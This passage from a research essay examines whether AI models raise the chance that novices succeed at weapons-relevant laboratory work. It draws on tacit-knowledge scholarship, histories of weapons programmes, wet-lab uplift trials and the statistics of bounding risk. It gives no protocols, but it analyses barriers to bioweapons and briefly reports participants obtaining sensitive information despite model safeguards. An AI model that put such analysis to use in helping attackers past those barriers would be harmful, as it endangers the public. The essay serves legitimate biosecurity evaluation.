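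Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that one requirement people had missed was a short wire between two of the parts. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy part on the bench, which made the wire too long. Visitors to a working laboratory copied its complicated metal frame, which held the heavy part up, close to the other one, so they got a short wire without knowing they needed it.

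Builders also lost time on precision they didn't need. One laboratory thought it had to machine its electrodes very accurately, and found this impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

He didn't claim that written sources could never be enough, because somebody might always reinvent the laser. A sociologist can note that possibility without analyzing it further, but a proof about attackers has to cover an attacker who works out what the written sources leave out.

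### The hand, the team and the unwritten

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* observes that the slogan is vague about why people can't tell. They may be unable to put everything they know into words at once, or some of it may be impossible for them ever to put into words.

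Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" had combined. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, such as the length of the wire. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language. In weapons work, the team matters more than the society, because each member knows their own part of the job and nobody knows all of it.

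AI can most easily supply knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Once one person has mentioned the short wire on a forum, a model can learn about it, and a model that is good enough at physics could work it out without the forum post. Manual skill is harder to supply, because although a chatbot can look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong, the person still has to practise. In a team, AI can replace a specialist who only gives advice more easily than a colleague who takes over the experiment at night.

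In the laboratory case, the procedure may be stalling because the user lacks one unwritten detail, and a good answer would fix the problem that afternoon. Or the user may lack manual skill, and the same answer might change little for weeks. Even the user may not know which is the cause.

Collins also treats a task as less tacit once a machine can do it. Polanyi gave a formula for how a cyclist must steer to stay upright. No human can ride by following it, but a robot might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success can't change what the cyclist knows, so Collins has confused the knowledge with the task. The objection seems right as philosophy, but a world model needs to record both what people know and which tasks machines can do, because an attacker who lacks a skill can use a machine that performs the task.

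### A design is not a bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this question for nuclear weapons in 1995. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

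In June 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American atomic bomb design. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. They acknowledge that a country wrecked by war also had to build an industry to make the fissile material, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. Dennis gives a closer comparison in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two tests failed. They were deliberately trying something new, so missing skill may not fully explain these failures either.

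People can produce a design without any of this experience. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of weapons, worked on a design from unclassified sources but didn't have to build it.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. In a world model, an attacker without the skill would therefore need more money, time and attempts. That could still defeat a lone attacker, who has less money and time than a government and can make fewer attempts.

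MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they can't rule out simpler routes to a crude but workable weapon. This is awkward for a verifier because a worst-case bound has to cover the easiest route, even if nobody has tried it, and history shows only how hard the routes people took were.

### Programmes that learned slowly

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, thinks the real obstacle to making biological weapons is expertise. She thinks analysts overlook it because the materials and equipment have ordinary uses, which can make these weapons look easier to make than nuclear ones. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading civilian scientists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn the weapons work, even though experienced colleagues from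 another institute trained them. The Americans, who had nobody to learn from when they started, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Skill with one organism also helped little with another, so a group that switched organisms after a failure largely had to start again.

Money has not reliably turned information into biological weapons. The Soviet programme lasted about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but its most ambitious work never got past the exploratory stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) titles its chapter on the programme "failed integration". Scientists learn from one another by working together, but secrecy gives managers a reason to keep them apart. Her article of the same name finds the same difficulties in small programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had members with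 graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, but it spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

An attacker who works alone has no team to coordinate, but also has nobody to learn from. The skilled friend who raises the attacker's chance from 3 to 8 percent also has to keep the secret.

A verifier can't get a tight bound from this record. Even if ten comparable groups had tried and all had failed, each could have had a 26 percent chance of success, because ten groups with that chance would all fail about one time in twenty. At the same level of confidence, supporting the 5 percent limit would take 59 failures in a row. Only a handful of programmes are known, they differed enormously, and there may have been others that never became known.

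These programmes also predate modern AI, so their failures are evidence about what attackers can do without its help. That evidence counts against a developer's claim that attackers are already highly capable, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what the same people could have done with a patient AI adviser available at any hour.

Experts' impressions may be a worse guide than the historical record. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could do such work, he first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through it stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists reacted the same way. A regulator who relied on the first answer would have overestimated the group's chance of succeeding without assistance, and that mistake can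 lead to accepting a false proof of low uplift. The second answer may also be biased, because listing the obstacles makes almost any project look hard.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, argues in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing such threats or designing policy. Her criticism applies even more strongly to a proof, because an explanation like "failed integration" may be a good account of what went wrong but has no unit of measurement.

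### Can AI put the skill into words?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, argues that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. It starts with Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who taught himself to make a bomb from online sources. Instructions alone weren't enough for him. He also had to work around practical constraints, choose between alternatives and troubleshoot repeatedly, according to the account of the paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026).

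Brent and McKelvey broke this kind of work into elements that a language model can describe. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological test case and judged their guidance accurate. They believe models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

Brent and McKelvey's argument is strong where the missing knowledge simply hasn't been written down, as is true of much troubleshooting. Breivik's success is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove a limit, because one case is enough to refute the premise that untrained people can't do demanding technical work alone. But we can't tell from it how often such people succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. Breivik also worked with chemicals, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point is that living organisms behave unpredictably. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than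 the biological work they have in mind, but a complex procedure can still be predictable.

The conversations with the models show that the advice was accurate, but not that a reader could use it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe access to information as one early step in a long process. They knew of no study that had connected it to the later steps, though researchers have since run controlled trials with novices on some laboratory tasks.

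A person who is likely to succeed at each stage of a project can still be unlikely to complete it. If a project has ten stages and a person has an 80 percent chance at each, their chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Small improvements are still a concern, because help that raises the chance at each stage to 90 percent raises the chance of completing the project to about 35 percent.

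Retries matter even more. If the person can try each stage three times, and each try is independent, they complete the project 92 percent of the time without help. But real attempts are rarely independent. The British group with the dead laser could have built the same copy a hundred times without getting it to work. Trying again helps mainly when people can find out what went wrong, so an AI that is good at diagnosing failures could be dangerous even if it never gives a new instruction.

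### What can an attacker buy?

An attacker who lacks a skill can sometimes bring in someone who has it or buy a machine that replaces it. Dennis describes a 1930s physicist who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and brought in a graduate of the laboratory that invented it. He also describes a technique for copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", though laboratories now buy a machine for it. Revill and Jefferson find that information and communications technology has also eroded some tacit knowledge.

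Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is less impressed by new tools, including AI, because they require new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to a 2024 summary of her views from George Mason University, where she teaches. Machines rarely automate a whole task, and someone has to notice when they go wrong.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how AI and people can divide the work. OpenAI and a biosecurity company asked GPT-5 to improve a common, harmless laboratory procedure. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model used those results to propose more. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. GPT-5 took over much of the work of deciding what to try next, but trained people still did the physical lab work.

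The partners also built a robot that reads a procedure in plain English and carries it out. They had it run the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement raised the yield 2.1-fold when the robot ran it and 2.4-fold when scientists did, so the robot measured the benefit about as well as people did. But its absolute yields were about ten times lower. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and the nuances of how people handle cells. Some of that is what Collins would call somatic knowledge.

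This was one procedure, and the engineers had tuned the robot for it. But automation is spreading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts parts of "increasingly automated biological workflows" among the AI-enabled tools now driving progress in biotechnology (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

An attacker can buy materials, equipment and, if a supplier is willing, skilled labour. Patience and the judgement to tell a competent contractor from a bad one are harder to buy. Because some skills can be bought, a world model can't treat skill as a fixed property of the attacker. It has to include what they could buy and at what price. Prices fall as machines improve, so a bound that was sound when the developer proved it may no longer hold a year later, even if the attacker has learned nothing.

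### Why cyber misuse is different

Much of the practical work in a cyber attack is typing commands and reading the output, and an AI agent can do both. The attacker may only have to choose a target and pay for the computing, so turning the AI's output into harm can require very little human skill. This makes the attacker levels OC1 to OC5 harder to use, because a beginner with a capable agent may perform like someone several levels higher.

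Software also returns results quickly. OpenAI's partners chose their laboratory procedure partly because each round of experiments took only one or two days. An agent that tests one idea a minute can test 1,440 in a day. If each idea has an independent 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 76 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a single laboratory attempt with the same odds.

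Some cyber attacks still need people. Somebody may have to talk an employee into something, or turn access to a computer into money without getting caught. An attack on a factory can depend on how that site operates, which its staff may never have written down. But where an AI agent can do the whole job, modeling in detail how the attacker learns adds almost nothing. The developer needs to model what the agent can do and how well the target can resist it.

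### What has anyone measured?

For biological misuse, the six-part description of the attacker needs more detail. Practical skill has to be split into unwritten knowledge, skill of the hand and what a team can do together. The rule for how the attacker's state changes has to include diagnosis and the option of paying someone else. The evidence for these is very uneven:

| What the model needs | What evidence there is |
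|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's advice | Brent and McKelvey's conversations with three models from 2024 |
| Time and money a project uses | Histories of a few state programmes and one cult |
| A novice's skill of the hand | Controlled trials on some laboratory tasks |
| How well a machine replaces that skill | OpenAI's comparison on one procedure |
| What a team loses through secrecy | Interviews, with no scale |
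| Chance of finding out why an attempt failed | Anecdotes, such as the British laser builders |
| Price of hiring the missing skill | No figures in any of these works |

Filling in each row separately wouldn't be enough, because the same shortfall can matter a great deal in one project and hardly at all in another. A robot that produces a tenth of the normal yield is good enough for comparing two versions of a procedure, but the project stops if the next stage needs more material than the robot can produce.

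## What have trials found when AI helps people with laboratory work?

The largest trial of AI help with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and had them work alone on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Three of the tasks were considered core because together they model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials in the trial were low-risk.

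*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The researchers deliberately made the work hard. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received guidance only on safety. They got a goal for each task and had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and work out how the equipment operated. They could try as often as they liked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

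| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Cell culture (core) | 69 percent | 55 percent |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| All three core tasks | 5 percent | 7 percent |

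Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) showed the clearest sign of a benefit. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without, and this wider gap passed the threshold. People with AI also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days sooner on average, and an attacker short of time could use those days for other work.

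So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent). After seeing how low the rates were, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also reduce success, but the model gives an 86 percent probability that it helps at all.

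They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and measured the share of each group that reached each step. The share was higher in the AI group for 21 of the steps. Because a group that leads early in a task tends to stay ahead, the steps within a task aren't independent, and this result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped is between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

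### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed a three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

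After a second attempt, four of the five volunteers with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but its own counts add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so neither total measures what the volunteers could have done alone.

An early version of the pilot used a model with vision and speech. It repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only model did not make this mistake, but some volunteers complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

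Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person fails. That is good advice for finding out how AI helps, but a verifier needs a number that holds despite this variation.

### Much larger gains on a computer

AI clearly helps with laboratory work that is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per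 question. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the accuracies behind the multiplier as about 5 percent for novices without AI and 17 percent for those with it. These rounded figures would make the ratio nearer 3.4. The gain is large by either ratio, but novices with AI still got about five in six questions wrong. An uplift limit uses the difference in accuracy, which is 12 percentage points here.

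Earlier studies with weaker models found much less. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise, neither of which found that AI significantly improved the planning of an attack.

Developers have since tested experienced biologists, again on written tasks rather than in the lab. In its 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. Anthropic had reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 that AI nearly doubled experts' scores on a related task. Both gains are bigger than the 1.4-fold estimate from the eight-week trial, and both were measured in people who would need less help in the lab.

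### Why gains on paper shrink at the bench

People get less out of a model than it can offer. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 percent on a widely used test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices used older models, which may explain some of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues also found that AI working alone often beat novices using it. In the eight-week trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and the heaviest users of the models were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

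A novice also has trouble recognising a bad answer. Experts write most test questions, use technical terms, and can often tell when a reply is wrong. Hindustan Times quoted Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner who asks why a laboratory procedure has stalled may also leave a crucial detail out of the description.

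Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey tacit knowledge better than reading text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In the DNA task, choosing the wrong materials was a bigger obstacle than it first appeared. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many participants had requested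 the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

Those choices required no manual skill, only information that the AI could have supplied but often got wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If better advice had put all 60 people on the right path, and they had then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been clumsier. Still, a world model that used the original result as a limit on human skill would have partly captured the errors of a particular generation of software.

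Written tests may also overstate AI's ability because the evidence in them is tidier than most real lab results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, on the grounds that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

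| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The direction of the error matters for an uplift limit, because overestimating novices' unassisted success rate can hide the effect of AI. If a developer assumed that rate was 30 percent when it was really 7 percent, AI could raise it to 30 percent and the developer would report no uplift. The former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned also erred in this direction at first.

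Learning the result changed the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the other group succeeded, they put the chance at 0.7 percent. They seem to think that causing an outbreak takes much more than success in the laboratory. For real repeats of the trial, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They made those predictions well before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, which gives some reason to expect higher success rates.

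Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, drew lessons from it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks the trial was valuable partly because its surprising result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. But he doesn't think anyone knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world, and he wants policymakers to treat them as one source of evidence among several.

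### What can a trial certify?

Suppose a developer wanted to use the trial to support a claim that an attacker's chance of success is within the 5 percent limit. Completing three practice tasks isn't the same as acquiring a dangerous capability, but even if it were, four of 77 people succeeded, which is 5.2 percent and slightly over the limit. The true rate could be much higher, because another 77 people might have succeeded more often.

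The standard exact method finds the highest success rate p that is still compatible with so few successes. For the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, this is the p at which four or fewer successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(77, k) p^k (1 − p)^(77 − k) = 0.025

Here C(77, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 77 people succeed. The solution is p ≈ 0.128, so the trial supports an upper limit of about 13 percent. A developer who needs only an upper limit could assign the whole 5 percent of permitted error to it, which lowers the limit to 11.5 percent.

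The trial also does not show that uplift is below the limit of 1.5 used as an example earlier. The measured difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with an average uplift of almost 7 points, so they do not establish that the effect is small.

If nobody succeeds, the calculation becomes simple. The chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Read the other way round, it gives the number of people who must all fail before a trial can support a given limit:

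| Limit on each person's chance | People needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

A limit of one in a million on each attacker's chance of success is reasonable for a catastrophe. If a thousand attackers each had that chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.1 percent. But showing that the limit is met with three million people, each working the trial's 156 hours, would take 468 million hours in the laboratory. If one of them succeeded, the developer would need about 4.7 million people instead.

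Testing the stages of a project separately seems to let a small trial show that success is very unlikely. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Suppose a project has six stages, a different group of 30 people attempts each one (180 people in total), and no one succeeds. The rule of three limits the chance of success at each stage to 10 percent, and multiplying the six limits gives one in a million for the whole project.

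The multiplication is valid only if passing one stage makes a person no more likely to pass the next, and the eight-week trial suggests otherwise. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the production task, so anyone who completed both the production task and the DNA task had completed all three core tasks. Of the 76 people in the internet-only group, 9 completed the production task and 14 completed the DNA task. If the two were independent, about 1.7 people would be expected to complete both (76 × (9/76) × (14/76)), but five did. In the AI group, about two would be expected to complete both, and four did.

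This is partly because people who dropped out failed everything, but people also differ in ability. Hong and colleagues found that a statistical model predicted the results better when it gave each participant a separate ability level, and that people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. A limit for the whole adversary class has to hold for the few people who are good at everything, and they do much better than the averages suggest.

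A 95 percent confidence limit also falls short of a proof, because the method that produces it can be wrong up to one time in twenty. If developers ran a separate trial for each of twenty models, and each limit had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Stricter confidence levels reduce this chance but require even more people.

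### Whom, what and how long

All these calculations treat the participants as a random sample of the people the guarantee covers, but attackers don't sign up for paid studies. Four-fifths of the participants in the eight-week trial were undergraduates, who earned an hourly wage and could leave at any time. Researchers barred them from asking anyone for help or studying the tasks in their own time, both of which a determined attacker would do.

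The participants' work was easier than an attacker's in other ways. They had a stocked laboratory, while an attacker has to find one and get the materials. They also never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Nobody knows how large these differences are, so we can't assume they cancel out. A verifier that needs an upper limit can't lower it to account for the attacker's extra difficulties until somebody has measured those too.

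The trial also lasted only eight weeks, whereas the Soviet scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied needed about five years. In cell culture, half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, but the internet-only group didn't reach that point until day 45, with less than two weeks left. Some of the other tasks opened only partway through the trial. Many people were probably still improving when it ended.

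Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and GPT-5 reached the participants only about two weeks before the end. The trial had taken four people more than a year to set up, and it cost $1.9 million. In his METR post, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers can apply to every model. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that it still controls. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, including any model that people can download. This problem is worse for a guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold when the chatbot sends the answer, but the trial that could support it will have used an older chatbot.

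The most serious gap is that nobody appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work, even though it helps them a lot on written tasks and they have fewer practical obstacles left to overcome. A complete novice is also a poor stand-in for an attacker who is stuck at one stage, because that attacker has already completed the earlier ones. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting expert trials now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit in large numbers, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

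## Can a model of human learning predict what someone will be able to do?

A trial measures how particular people do particular tasks with the AI available at the time. With a good enough model of how people learn, researchers could also predict how a novice would do after a year instead of eight weeks, or with next year's chatbot. Psychologists have studied practice for about a century, and teaching software has recorded millions of students' answers, so models of learning are based on far more data than the laboratory trials are.

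### Learning curves

People get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. The power law of practice, which Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom established as the standard account in 1981, describes this with the formula

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b)

where T(N) is the time a person takes on attempt N, and b sets how fast they improve. If b is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time.

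The main alternative to the power law is an exponential curve, in which each attempt removes a fixed share of the time the person could still save, so their time approaches a floor. Suppose someone takes 60 minutes on their first attempt at a procedure and 30 on their tenth. A power curve through those points reaches 15 minutes on the hundredth attempt and keeps falling. An exponential curve with a floor of 20 minutes also fits both points. If the procedure only works when it takes less than 18 minutes, the person first succeeds on about the 55th attempt under the power law and never succeeds under the exponential curve. Over the first ten attempts, the curves differ by at most about six minutes, which normal variation between attempts could hide.

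*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that the power law comes from averaging. If one learner improves quickly and another slowly, each along an exponential curve, their average improves steeply while the fast learner is improving and then flattens out, much like a power curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly and then picks up, did best in a clear majority of the kinds of task it examined. An attacker who learns this way could look stuck shortly before improving a lot.

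Both laws mainly describe how quickly people do things they can already do, rather than whether someone whose laboratory procedure keeps failing will ever get it to work.

### Estimating mastery from answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing models success instead of speed. Teaching software uses it to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. It treats mastery of a skill as all or nothing and keeps a running probability, P, that the student has mastered it. Its four parameters are the starting value of P, the learning rate T, the slip rate s and the guess rate g. T is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered the skill will master it through one practice opportunity. The slip rate is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill still answers wrongly, and the guess rate is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly.

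After each answer, the software updates P by Bayes' rule:

P(mastery | correct) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

P(mastery | wrong) = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

It then allows for what the student learned from the attempt:

new P = P(mastery | answer) + [1 − P(mastery | answer)] × T

Suppose P starts at 0.2, with T = 0.1, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. A correct answer raises P to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or 0.53, and the learning step then raises it to 0.58. A wrong answer lowers P to 0.03, and the learning step then raises it to 0.13.

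The developer of a public chatbot never gets to mark the attacker's work. Without any answers, only the learning step remains, and after n practice opportunities

P = 1 − (1 − starting P) × (1 − T)^n

After ten opportunities, a learning rate of 0.02 gives a mastery probability of 0.35, a rate of 0.1 gives 0.72 and a rate of 0.3 gives 0.98. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on a number that the developer has to guess. Quizzing the user wouldn't solve this, because an expert who deliberately gave three wrong answers in the example would get an estimate of 0.11.

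### How accurate is knowledge tracing?

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, compared Bayesian knowledge tracing with five other models. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best neural network on all four sets of student records was deep knowledge tracing, which predicts the next answer from the student's earlier ones:

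| Student records | Bayesian | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| American middle-school mathematics | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Korean test preparation | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Australian university database course | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Taiwanese school mathematics | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The Bayesian scores may be unfairly low. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) reported 0.67 for a Bayesian model on records from the same American source, although a neural model again reached 0.75. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) found that specialised models outperform general-purpose language models at this task.

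To prove a 5 percent limit, a verifier needs correct probabilities as well as a correct ranking. In *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, the probabilities from a Bayesian model with preset parameters were off by about 12 percentage points on average. Tuning reduced the average error to about 3 points, and the neural model was off by about 1 point. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports errors between 0.06 and 2.4 points for various models on later records.

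These errors are small, but they are differences between predicted and actual results for groups of answers. A model that predicted the same overall average for every student was off by only 1.6 points, even though it couldn't tell students apart (its AUC was exactly 0.5). So a model can predict a group's results accurately and still badly misjudge its best member.

Mastery is also hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Meng and colleagues counted a student as ready to move on once a model's output reached 0.80. With that threshold, 89 percent of the American cases passed under the Bayesian model and 11 percent under deep knowledge tracing, partly because the Bayesian model estimates mastery while deep knowledge tracing estimates the chance of a correct next answer. A regulator who asked what share of users could do something would get very different answers depending on the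 model.

### ACT-R and Centaur

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed, is a general simulation of the mind that includes memory, attention and action. Each fact in its memory has an activation, which rises with every use and fades over time:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use, and d, usually 0.5, sets how fast the memory fades. Higher activation means faster and more reliable recall. ACT-R can therefore represent forgetting, which the knowledge-tracing formulas above leave out.

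But Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, point out that such systems typically need new components for each new kind of experiment. To model a laboratory procedure, someone would have to write out the knowledge and steps it requires. If success depends on tacit knowledge, that would include knowledge nobody has yet managed to write down.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur without hand-written components, by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For people left out of the training, Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64 percent to the choices they actually made, compared with about 57 percent for models designed for the individual experiments. Centaur also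 predicted choices better than a specialised model when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or added a third option. On logical reasoning questions, which were excluded from its training data, it assigned people's answers a mean probability of about 19 percent, up from 15 percent before the extra training. Questions with more possible answers are harder to predict, which may explain much of the drop from 64 percent.

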